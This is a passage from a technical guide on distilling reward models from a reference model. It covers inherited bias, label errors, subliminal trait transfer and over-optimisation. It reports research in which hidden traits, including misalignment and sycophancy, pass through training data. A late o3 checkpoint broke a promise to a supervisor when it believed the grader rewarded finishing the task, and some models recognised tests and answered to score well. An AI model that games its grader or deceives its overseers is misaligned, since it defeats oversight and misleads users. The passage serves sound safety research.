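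The difference is 9 points (64 minus 55) whatever people prefer, but the human labels show whether the extra preference is a mistake. If people also chose the reference model's version 64% of the time, the copy would be the more accurate of the two reward models. The pairs with known answers provide a similar check. If the copy prefers the reference model's wrong answers 30% of the time and the comparison model's wrong answers 18% of the time, while the control's figures are 24% and 22%, the copy is overrating the reference model's wrong answers.

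The developer should fix the decision rule before looking at the results. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, did this in a small study of models that coach dental hygiene students. They would report a bias towards the source of the training data only if a judge differed from a control judge in the predicted direction, with a confidence interval that excluded zero, for every student model. No judge met the criterion. A similar rule for reward models gives these readings:

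| Result | Reading |
|---|---|
| The copy and the control both favour the reference model about as much as people do | The reference model's text is better |
| Both favour it more than people do, by similar amounts | A general style bias, which the reference model's labels did not cause |
| The copy favours it more than the control does, but makes no more errors in its favour | The copy may be the better judge, so collect more human labels |
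| The copy favours it more than the control does, makes more errors in its favour, and the preference reverses when the roles swap | Inherited favouritism |
| The copy favours it more than the control does, but the preference does not reverse | The labels taught a style preference that is not tied to their author |

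## Testing whether values, errors and hidden traits have been passed on

A copied reward model can pick up unwanted content through three channels. Its labels contain the reference model's errors. The language model it starts from, which may be a different model, has its own values. Text written by the reference model can carry traits that no reader would notice, such as a preference for a particular animal. Each channel needs its own test because fixing one leaves the others open. Better labels, for example, do not change which language model the training started from.

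### Values from the starting network

Preference training changes only some of what a reward model's starting network has learned. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. Half of their 54 prompts asked for the best thing, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and half asked for the worst. Each reward model scored possible answers from two dictionaries that psychologists use to measure values in text. One dictionary lists words for agency (success, skills, capability) and for communion (love, friends, relationships).

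Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed on the prompts about the worst thing, so the rankings depended on the question as well as the word. The differences were moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

Public reward models differ in many ways besides their starting network, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion), using identical data and settings. This time they scored every token in the vocabulary. With about 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork collection, the gap between the two models narrowed during about the first third of training, then stayed constant. In runs on a second dataset, reducing the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs. A reward model built on Qwen2.5 favoured communion even more than the Gemma one, and still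 differed from the others after 100,000 pairs.

With some training methods, more data may not be enough to remove the starting model's values. Other researchers had trained two reward models, one from Llama and one from Gemma, on more than 630,000 pairs, and the two still differed strikingly. Their training method deliberately preserves the starting model's ability to write text, which may also preserve its values.

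Reward models inherit values from their starting network whether people or models supply the labels. Models labelled most of the Skywork pairs, and Christian and colleagues found that switching to the other dataset made little difference. A developer who replaces AI labels with human ones will therefore still have to deal with the starting network's values. It is less clear how much these values affect a policy trained with the reward model, because the researchers measured scores for one-word answers and did not train any policies.

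### Tracing the difference to the language models

The Llama and Gemma language models show the same split in the probabilities they give these words, both before and after instruction tuning. To find the largest differences across the whole vocabulary, Christian and colleagues used the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities as an implicit reward.

The plain log-ratio gives too much weight to tokens that neither model would ever write. Suppose one model gives a junk token a probability of $10^{-12}$ and the other gives it $10^{-8}$. The log-ratio is 9.2. If the same models give "Freedom" probabilities of 0.05 and 0.60, its log-ratio is only 2.5, although this difference would be obvious in their answers. The mixture-weighted log-ratio corrects for this by multiplying by the token's average probability under the two models:

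$$\text{MWLR} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p),$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the token's probabilities under the first and second model. "Freedom" now scores 0.81 and the junk token about 0.00000005.

To check the measure, Christian and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and compared it with the original. When they used the same chat format as in training, all ten words ranked highest. They then compared Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models of many sizes on the "greatest thing ever" prompt. In all 21 comparisons, "Freedom" scored as more characteristic of Llama than "Love" did. The gap generally grew with model size, so larger models are unlikely to remove the problem.

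### When label errors average out

Some errors in the reference model's labels do little harm. Suppose the labeller flips its verdict at random on a share $\varepsilon$ of pairs. If it would otherwise choose answer A with probability $q$, it now chooses A with probability

$$q' = (1-\varepsilon)\,q + \varepsilon\,(1-q) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,q.$$

With $q = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, this is 0.74. The score gap that best fits the labels falls from 2.20 to 1.05. A still scores higher, as it does for any $\varepsilon$ below one half, so the reward model ranks the answers correctly given enough data. However, the developer needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels, or 2.8 times as many here, and the smaller score gaps give the policy a weaker training signal.

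Systematic errors, like a judge's bias towards a style, do not average out. Suppose the labeller is again wrong on 20% of pairs, but always because it prefers a confident wrong proof to a hesitant correct one. Its accuracy is still 80%, but the reward model can learn to rank such pairs the wrong way round. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how much damage a labeller's errors will do.

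Errors average out only if the reward model cannot predict them from the prompt or the answers. This depends partly on the reward model, because a large network may learn a pattern in the errors that a smaller one cannot.

In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* whether a strong model can do better than the weaker model that labels its data. For reward modelling, they trained a small model on human preferences, had it label new pairs, and trained a larger model on those labels. They measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

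$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model on weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model on human labels} - \text{weak model}}.$$

If a weak model is right on 60% of pairs, and a strong model is right on 75% when trained on human labels but 61.5% when trained on the weak model's labels, the strong model has recovered 10% of the gap between 60% and 75%. Burns and colleagues found that reward models recovered about this much, and rarely more than 20%. Recovery was often much higher on standard language tasks. A developer who uses an older model to label data for a more capable one should therefore not expect the new model to avoid the old one's mistakes.

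Later work has tried to improve the training data that the weak model supplies. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) identifies noise and bias in the weak model's answers as the problem. Its method generates training text by favouring tokens that the weak model became more likely to write after preference training. Comparing the model before and after that training cancels errors that both versions share, but not errors that the training introduced. Using models with 3 billion parameters to train ones with 7 and 8 billion, the method beat earlier weak-to-strong methods on two chat benchmarks. However, language models judge the answers on both benchmarks, and the experiments trained policies rather than reward models, so they don't directly update the low figure from 2023.

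### Why a panel of judges helps less than it should

One remedy for a judge's systematic errors is to have several different models vote. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is wrong on 10.4% of pairs. With nine such judges, it is wrong on 2%.

However, different models make many of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers that 349 models on one leaderboard gave to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had chosen at random. For 71 models on a second leaderboard, the figures were 60% and 33%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even after allowing for company and architecture,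 so a developer who picks the most accurate models as judges will tend to get judges that share errors.

Their measure does not translate directly to preference labels, because a pair has only one wrong verdict and two judges who are both wrong always agree. The useful measure is how often they are wrong on the same pairs. Suppose each judge has a 20% chance of being wrong on any pair, and that the judges are either all correct or all wrong on half of the pairs and err independently on the other half. A majority vote of three judges is then wrong on 15.2% of pairs and a vote of nine on 11%. Adding more judges cannot bring the error rate below 10%, because they are all wrong together on that share of pairs.

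Kim and colleagues also used individual models as judges of other models' answers, counting an answer as correct if it matched the judge's own. Each judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked the errors they shared as correct. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong when its own answer was wrong. A reward model trained on these judgements would penalise a policy for correctly answering questions the judge got wrong.

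### Traits hidden in unrelated text

The third channel does not require any visible error. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect called subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, they gave the teacher a system prompt saying that it loves cats, then had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They filtered out everything that was not a number and trained a student on the lists without the prompt. The student then named cats as its favourite animal more often than before. They also found that misaligned behaviour could spread in this way.

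An experiment with handwritten digits shows the effect in a simpler form. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a teacher network that has the usual outputs for classifying digits and extra "ghost" outputs that are never trained on labels. The ghost outputs change during training only because they share the network's inner layers. A student with the same initial weights then trains to match the teacher's ghost outputs on images of pure noise, and learns to recognise digits without having seen any. Hinton and colleagues' student also learned to recognise 3s without seeing any, but its training images included other digits.

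Cloud and colleagues explained this with a theorem that assumes teacher and student start from the same weights. Let $\Delta_T$ be a small change to the teacher's weights, and let the matrix $J$ describe how the outputs on the training inputs respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by $J\Delta_T$. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference, with step size $\eta$, changes the student's weights by $\Delta_S = \eta J^\top J\Delta_T$, so

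$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student's step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the training inputs are. If the teacher's change came from a gradient step on some objective, such as praising cats, then to a first approximation, a small enough step cannot make the student worse at that objective.

Suppose a model has two weights. The first controls how much it likes cats, and the sum of the two is its output on number lists. The teacher raises the first weight by 0.1, so its output rises by 0.1. With a step size of 0.5, a student that imitates this output raises both weights by 0.05. The student gains half of the teacher's increase in liking for cats, plus a change in the second weight that the teacher never made. Something similar may happen in real models. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 traits in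 each of three categories and found that traits related to the teacher's often increased more than the teacher's own trait did.

The theorem covers one small step near the shared starting point. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that it does not guarantee the same alignment later in training. The theorem also gives no guarantee when the two models start from different weights, though this does not prove that transfer is impossible in that case.

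### How far the shared start matters

Early experiments found little transfer between models with different starting weights, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a shared start is required. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that in small open models from the Pythia family, a shared start is not necessary but makes transfer through numbers far stronger. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students trained on number lists ended up with a stronger preference for the teacher's favorite animal than any control student. The median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, only 19% of students did so, and their median increase was 0.8 points.

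In on-policy distillation, by contrast, same-model pairs had no consistent advantage, and a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Part of the explanation is that the teacher's probabilities include those for animal names, even when no animal appears in the text. When Tang and colleagues limited the loss to the teacher's ten most likely tokens and removed animal names from it, transfer fell sharply.

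Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports the same for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Tang and colleagues did find the effect with full training, but in a model with 160 million parameters.

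Test results also depend on the system prompt. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the system prompt was the same as in training, but in only 13% when there was no system prompt. A developer who tests a model without its training prompt could easily miss an inherited trait.

### Can preference labels carry a hidden trait?

The experiments above used the teacher's text or probabilities. A preference label contains at most one bit, and the policy may have written both answers. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether such labels can still pass on a trait. They had Qwen2.5-7B write five number lists for each prompt. A second copy, the judge, computed how much more likely each list became under a system prompt about loving a certain animal. The list with the largest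 increase became the preferred answer, and the list with the smallest became the rejected one.

They trained one student on these labels by direct preference optimisation and another on the same labels reversed, then compared them on 50 questions about favourite animals. The student with the original labels gave the judge's animal a higher probability than the other student did on 96% of questions for lions, 82% for cats and 52% for pandas. If the labels had no effect, the figure should be about 50%.

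This judge was built to expose the trait, since subtracting the neutral score removes nearly everything else. When Magistrali and colleagues instead asked a prompted judge which of two lists it preferred, as developers normally would, the figures were 12% for lions, 0% for cats and 34% for pandas. They took this as a sign that ordinary judging resists the effect. But 50% would mean no difference, so the 0% shows that the two cat students did differ, in the opposite direction from the one expected. The 50 questions all compare the same two trained students, so chance differences between training runs could produce extreme figures in either direction, which is also a reason for caution about the 96%.

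In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used many more training runs and did not subtract a neutral score. Their students had 1 to 2 billion parameters and wrote invented syllables or numbers. The judge was a copy of the student with a preference for one animal, and the reward was the log-probability it gave to the student's text. They compared each run with a matching run whose judge preferred another animal. Of 48 combinations of student, judge type, text type and animals, two failed a validity check and 17 showed clear transfer.

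The effects were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%, and the students' actual answers rarely changed. But their cause, the difference between the judges' scores, is well established. In two combinations, Kim and Choi replaced both judges' scores with their average, which removed only that difference, and the transfer disappeared. They also tried judges with a system prompt about valuing harshness. One student's description of itself became harsher, but the choices implied by its probabilities shifted by no more than one percentage point.

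According to Kim and Choi, a trait passes from judge to student only if two conditions hold. First, the trait must affect the judge's scores, for example by raising the scores of strings that share letters with the animal's name. Second, reinforcing the strings whose scores rise must also shift the student's preference. Judges from another model family, and larger judges, met the first condition but mostly not the second, because they favoured different strings. Kim and Choi detected no transfer from these judges.

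A related method does work across model families. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) started from 740,000 existing preference pairs and kept their labels. A small model picked the 25,000 pairs whose preferred answer gained most, relative to the rejected one, when the model's system prompt described extreme sycophancy. Training on this subset made five different models more sycophantic, including four unrelated to the small model. A prompt describing an evil AI produced a subset that made models more misaligned. These pairs contain ordinary language rather than numbers, so they can carry much more meaning. Developers who use a model to filter preference data should therefore consider what the filter favours, even if the labels are human.

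None of these three studies trained a separate reward model on the labels and then used it to train a policy, and there seems to be no published test of both steps together. Adding a reward model could weaken a hidden trait, or the reward model could learn the judge's pattern so well that reinforcement learning amplifies it.

### Checks for each channel

To separate the starting network's values from the labeller's, a developer can train four small reward models on the same answer pairs, using two starting networks and two labellers. Suppose they rank an agency word above a communion word this often:

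| Starting network | Labels from model A | Labels from model B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 62% | 60% |
| Gemma | 48% | 46% |

Changing the network moves the result by 14 points, while changing the labeller moves it by 2, so new labels would achieve little. This test matters most when the reward model starts from the reference model, because it is then impossible to tell from a single reward model whether its values came from the network or the labels. Scoring one-word answers takes little compute, but the developer should repeat the test with full answers.

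The most useful data for testing errors is a set of questions that the reference model gets wrong and whose correct answers are known. The developer measures how often the copied reward model scores the reference model's wrong answer above a correct one, and compares that rate with the rate for a reward model trained on correct labels for the same training pairs. The developer then repeats the measurement with copies trained on a quarter, half and all of the labels. If the mistakes become rarer with more labels, they were mostly noise. If they persist or increase, the copy is learning them from the labels, and the developer needs correct labels for that kind of question.

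The same questions can show whether a panel is worth paying for. If two judges are each wrong on 20% of pairs and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on 4% of pairs. If both are wrong on 12%, this is the case described above, where even a very large panel is wrong on 10% of pairs.

To test for hidden traits, the developer trains one policy against the copy and another against a reward model with a different labeller, then asks both finished policies about a list of traits, including traits similar to those that cause concern. The system prompt should match the one used in training. Detecting small effects takes several runs of each policy; Kim and Choi used at least eight pairs of runs for every combination. Before training, the developer can also use a sample of the policy's answers to check Kim and Choi's two conditions, which are that the judge's suspected trait affects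 its scores and that the answers it favours would push the policy towards that trait. For harshness and similar traits, these checks correctly predicted that three combinations would show no transfer. Choosing a judge from another model family is a sensible precaution, but the results on filtered preference data show that it does not fully prevent transfer.

These checks find only traits that someone thought to look for. Hu and colleagues' method, SALVE, doesn't need a list of traits. It keeps the model's weights fixed and searches for a system prompt that makes the training data as likely as possible. It first learns the prompt as a set of numerical vectors, then has the model put the prompt into words and keeps the wording that fits the data best. On number lists from teacher models that loved an animal, 18 of 20 recovered prompts named the right animal, even though a reader would see only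 numbers. SALVE also recovered the hidden trait from the filtered preference pairs for almost every model tested, in at least one of three attempts, and it nearly always returned generic prompts for randomly chosen pairs. So far, it has been tried only on datasets built to contain a hidden trait, and a single prompt may capture only the strongest effect in the data. A prompt that names an unwanted trait is a good reason to investigate, but a generic prompt does not show that the data is free of hidden traits.

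## Watching for over-optimisation when a policy is trained against the copy

Over-optimisation means training a policy past the point where a rising reward score still means better answers. A copied reward is especially prone to this because the reward model approximates the reference model's judgements, which themselves only approximate human preferences. Training pushes the policy towards whatever answers the reward model scores highly, including any that are overrated because of errors in either approximation.

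### How the search magnifies small errors

Write $u(x,y)$ for how good an answer really is to the people the developer has in mind. The copied reward is then

$$r(x,y) = u(x,y) + e_{\text{ref}}(x,y) + e_{\text{copy}}(x,y),$$

where $e_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's misjudgement and $e_{\text{copy}}$ is the reward model's departure from the reference model. Testing the reward model on held-out labels from the reference model measures only $e_{\text{copy}}$, and only on answers like those in the dataset.

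Reward model errors that average zero still do harm, because training pushes the policy towards answers with high scores. Suppose 100 answers are equally good and the reward model's errors on them follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. The answer with the highest score will be overrated by about 1.25 points on average.

A consistent bias grows faster still. As in the earlier example of a judge that favours a style, a bonus of 0.4 with $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the odds of that style by $e^4$, or about 55. A style that appears in 10% of the anchor policy's answers would appear in 86% of the trained policy's. The bonus can also make worse answers more likely. If the style lowers an answer's real quality by 0.3, the answer's reward is still 0.1 higher, which multiplies its odds by 2.7.

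A stronger KL penalty reduces the effect. With $\beta = 0.5$, the style appears in only 20% of answers. But it also holds back real improvements just as much, because a genuine advantage of 0.4 enters the formula in the same way.

### How the true score rises and then falls

The classic measurements of over-optimisation come from a study of copied rewards, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Gao, Schulman and Hilton could not afford enough human labels, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the resulting labels. They then optimised a policy against each copy and scored the results with the gold model. They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one the copy scores highest.

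The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the copy's score kept rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy to the optimised one. The gain in gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ take different values for the two methods. A larger $b$ means that over-optimisation sets in sooner. With illustrative values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, best-of-$n$ sampling reaches its highest gain at $d = 2$, a divergence of 4. Since the divergence of best-of-$n$ is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, this means choosing among about 150 answers. At $d = 4$ the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

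The gold score fell, so the copies must have had some kind of error other than simple random noise, such as overrating unusual answers that appear only under heavy optimisation. If the copy's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, part of the gain in the copy's score would come from the noise, but the gold score would never fall.

Gao and colleagues also varied the parts of the set-up:

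- Larger reward models gave higher gold scores, and the coefficients changed smoothly enough with size to predict the peak.
- With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Going over the same labels four times did not help, but four times as many labels did.
- A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.
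- A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It didn't raise the gold score at any given divergence, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, so a safe KL limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other. Because the gold model both labelled the training data and judged the final results, $e_{\text{ref}}$ was zero by construction. If a developer's reference model also misjudges answers, the true score will probably peak earlier or lower than in these curves.

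The 2022 experiments used GPT-3 models and found no clean rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They had a 70-billion-parameter gold model label up to 300,000 pairs and trained copies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The highest gold score that a copy could deliver grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of labels. In their theoretical model, the gain is at most about

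$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $M$ is the number of labels, $\sigma$ is the spread of gold scores and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The KL allowance should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of labels, so ten times as many labels justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence. With $p = 1$, going from 10,000 labels to 100,000 would raise the maximum gain by about 12%.

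This is a poor return even on cheap AI labels, and the extra labels do not reduce $e_{\text{ref}}$. The exact formula is less certain than the general pattern, because a plain logarithm fitted the smallest copy's results almost as well. Aouad and colleagues also tested only best-of-$n$ and a reweighting of sampled answers, without training a policy. In reviewing other work since 2022, they note that direct preference optimisation shows the same rise and fall, although it has no separate reward model. Ensembles of reward models reduce over-optimisation but do not eliminate it.

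### Teacher hacking

Distillation can go wrong in a similar way. In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) set up an experiment in which they could measure every step. They used a 3-billion-parameter model, the oracle, as the ground truth. They fine-tuned a teacher and a smaller student on a limited set of the oracle's answers, then distilled the teacher into the student on many more prompts. In the main example, on news summaries, the teacher had 800 million parameters and the student 250 million.

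"On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation" defines teacher hacking as when the student gets closer to the teacher but further from the oracle during training. This differs from ordinary overfitting, where the student stops getting closer to the teacher on new prompts. The paper reports both distances on held-out prompts, and the distance to the teacher kept falling.

Teacher hacking appeared when the student trained for 50 passes on a fixed set of the teacher's answers. The student's distance from the oracle fell, then rose. It did not rise when either the teacher or the student generated new answers for every pass. This is probably because a fixed set contains only one sampled answer per prompt, so repeated passes teach the student the random details of that sample. With new samples, these details differ each time and average out.

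Other results fit this explanation. For a fixed total number of answers, using fewer prompts with several answers each made teacher hacking worse. Keeping all the prompts and collecting two or three answers for each reduced it. One to three passes over a fixed set did no harm.

Developers have no oracle, but Tiapkin and colleagues found a sign of teacher hacking that doesn't require one. They plotted the distance to the teacher on held-out prompts against training time, on logarithmic scales. With fresh answers, the distance fell along a straight line, but with fixed answers, the curve departed from a straight line at around the time teacher hacking began.

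Collecting new scores from the teacher throughout training is not always worth the extra compute. In *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers*, Ai, Lin and colleagues (2026) warn that reusing the teacher's stored scores makes its errors persist. They therefore use problems the teacher solved to estimate which stored scores the student can learn from. Their method took about 22 GPU hours, compared with 36–48 for methods that collect new scores throughout, and did as well or better on several benchmarks.

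Training the student on fresh answers does not remove the teacher's consistent errors, because a student that matches the teacher perfectly makes the same errors.

### Why one distillation run improved and another collapsed

On-policy distillation can collapse into long, repetitive answers even though it uses fresh student text throughout. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared a successful run with a collapsed one. They treat the teacher as a reward model because this kind of distillation is reinforcement learning on the teacher's log-probabilities.

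In the good run, the teacher was JustRL-1.5B, which other researchers had made by training the student model further with reinforcement learning. In the bad run, the teacher was Qwen3-4B and the student was the pretrained model Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The table gives results on the AIME mathematics competitions from 2024 to 2026.

| Run | Model | Accuracy | Average tokens | Answers at the length limit | Severely repetitive |
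|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Teacher | 39.3% | 9,300 | 13.8% | 0% |
| Good | Student before | 20.9% | 11,190 | 12.5% | 0% |
| Good | Student after | 37.1% | 9,720 | 16.5% | 0% |
| Bad | Teacher | 19.6% | 3,090 | 2.1% | 0% |
| Bad | Student before | 0.2% | 1,180 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Bad | Student after | 5.4% | 8,160 | 99.4% | 38.0% |

The good run raised accuracy by 16.2 points, apparently without making any new problems solvable. Cui and colleagues sampled 256 answers per problem from the student before and after training. Where only the trained student had found a solution, they drew 768 more answers from the original student and checked the solutions by hand. This left no problem that only the trained student could solve. The success rate rose by an average of 22.6 points on problems the original student could already solve.

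Such a gain is large when the student has one attempt and small when it has many. Suppose training raises the success rate on a problem from 5% to 40%. With one attempt, the gain is 35 points. With 64 attempts, the original student already had a 96% chance of solving it at least once, so training can add at most about 4 points.

On-policy distillation may still be able to teach new skills. The teachers in both successful settings (the other teacher was DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview) came from the student's own starting model, so they may have had few new skills to pass on.

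In the bad run, the training loss fell as smoothly as in the good one, and accuracy rose by 5.2 points. A developer who watched only those two numbers would have missed the collapse. The student's new answers also remained likely under the original student, so they did not look sharply different from its earlier behaviour.

The problem was visible before training began. Cui and colleagues ranked the original student's answers by average reward per token and split them into ten equal groups. With JustRL-1.5B as the teacher, higher-reward groups had shorter answers and more correct ones. With Qwen3-4B, the highest-reward group had almost no correct answers and the most overlong and repetitive ones. Larger teachers, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, showed a similar pattern, so a teacher can reward repetitive text even if it almost never writes any.

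The selection gap measures how strongly the student absorbed the teacher's ranking. For a fixed set of the original student's answers, it compares how much training changed each answer's negative log-likelihood, which is lower for more probable text. The gap is the average change for the tenth of answers with the lowest rewards minus the average change for the tenth with the highest. It reached 0.07 in the good run and about 26 in the bad one. The student in the bad run had fitted an incorrect reward very closely.

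*Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains why repetition earns a high reward. Once a phrase has appeared several times in the student's text, both the student and the teacher expect it to appear again. After 16 repetitions, the divergence between them was 63 times smaller. When given the start of a student's loop, the teacher continued it in 93% of cases. Over one training run, the share of answers with such loops rose from 16.8% to 48.4%, and one student wrote "I hope it is correct" 149 times.

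Loops score well because a token's expected reward is minus the divergence between the two models at that point, so it can't be above zero. Ordinary reasoning gets a negative expected reward wherever the models differ, while a loop that both can predict gets almost zero. Suppose an answer has 200 ordinary tokens with an average reward of −0.3. Adding 800 loop tokens that average −0.001 raises the answer's average to −0.06. Most implementations also update each token on its own reward, so training makes the ordinary tokens less likely and hardly changes the probability of the loop.

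### Remedies for the collapse

Cui and colleagues tried two remedies without changing the teacher. One was masking, which excludes answers that reach the length limit from the loss. The masked run began to degenerate like the original but then recovered. Average accuracy on four sets of competition problems rose 3.08 points, from 10.16% to 13.24%, although only about 10% of the sampled answers still counted towards the loss. The gains were smaller with the two larger teachers, at 0.51 and 2.58 points, and accuracy fell on two of the four sets with Qwen3-8B.

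The other remedy was to start from a student that had already had supervised fine-tuning. That student rarely wrote the kind of text the teacher overrated, and it never collapsed. It reached 16.38%, though part of its lead came from starting as a stronger model.

Both remedies limit the bad answers that training can reinforce, but neither corrects the reward. They also target only one symptom. If a teacher overrated short, confident, wrong answers, masking at the length limit would not help.

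Yu and colleagues instead changed the training signal. They ignored tokens on which the teacher and student already agreed, capped the largest penalties, and directly raised the probability of tokens that the teacher favoured but the student rarely wrote. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student, accuracy was about 20%, compared with 7% for ordinary on-policy distillation, and the average answer fell from 22,395 tokens to 7,294.

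### Supervision that weakens along the student's text

Long answers cause problems even without loops. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, had a 1.5-billion-parameter student begin solutions to competition problems and a 32-billion-parameter teacher finish them. The more the student had written, the less often the teacher reached the right answer and the less confident it was about the next token, a decline the researchers call supervision fidelity decay. The teacher stayed much more confident when continuing its own text.

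A less confident teacher gives similar scores to many tokens, so its reward barely distinguishes better tokens from worse ones. In training, results improved as the maximum answer length rose from 3,000 to 9,000 tokens, levelled off at around 16,000, and were clearly worse at 39,000. Some of the fall in the teacher's accuracy may have a simpler cause, since a long unfinished solution has often already gone wrong.

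To counter the decay, Liu and colleagues added a reward for tokens that leave the teacher more confident at the next step. This raised a 7-billion-parameter student's average over six mathematics and coding benchmarks by 2.57 points, and by 4.92 points on AIME 2026 with answers of up to 39,000 tokens. But Yu and colleagues found that repetition also makes a teacher more confident, so anyone who uses this reward should watch closely for loops.

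The student's earlier mistakes can also mislead the teacher. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained students only on problems they usually or sometimes failed. The students' divergence from the teacher kept falling during training, but their accuracy also fell in all eight configurations they counted. The same code improved a weaker student by 4.6 points on easier problems. The size of the harm is uncertain because the main test had only 30 problems, and three runs of one configuration changed accuracy by 0, −6.7 and −20 points. Still, a falling divergence is not evidence that the student is improving, and choosing only the hardest prompts is risky when the teacher is given only the student's own attempt.

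### Policies that learn what the grader rewards

The drift described so far doesn't require the policy to represent where its scores come from. A capable model may also form beliefs about its grader and act on them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

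Good behaviour alone can't reveal this, because a model that serves its users and one that serves the grader act alike whenever the two want the same thing. The researchers therefore set them against each other. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented documents saying, for example, that the grader rewards one coding style and users prefer another. A second copy read documents with the preferences swapped. If $R$ is the rate at which a copy uses the style, the measure is

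$$R(\text{grader wants it, users don't}) - R(\text{users want it, grader doesn't}).$$

A positive result means the model agrees with the grader. Most results are on a log-odds scale, so that styles that are already very common or very rare can still show an effect.

The researchers applied the test to four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run, without safety training, of OpenAI's o3. Later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership and against an invented European law. When the documents set two of those three against each other, the result changed little over the run.

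The effect extended to honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then either keep the promise or break it to finish the work. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty. It broke the promise 9% of the time when they said that the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants the task finished. For an early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint had broken the promise at a rate close to 87%, so its honesty in the second condition seems to have depended on the belief that the grader would reward honesty.

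The grader in the documents was an automated code grader for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the result. It was not necessarily a copied reward model, so the experiment does not show that training against a copy makes a model reward-seeking. But training against a copy creates the same incentive, because predicting what the copy rewards is a good way for the policy to score highly.

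Reward-seeking also makes monitoring harder, because a reward-seeking policy tends to behave well on any check it takes for its grader. Højmark and colleagues found that some models recognised such a test and chose the answer users preferred because they predicted it would score well. Developers should therefore include some checks that look like ordinary use.

### What to log, and when to stop

The reward and the training loss are not enough to detect over-optimisation, because both looked normal in the runs that failed. The table lists other measurements and what a bad result on each suggests.

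| What to log | Warning sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| The starting policy's answers in ten groups by reward, before training | The top group is longer, more repetitive or less often correct | The reward already favours bad answers |
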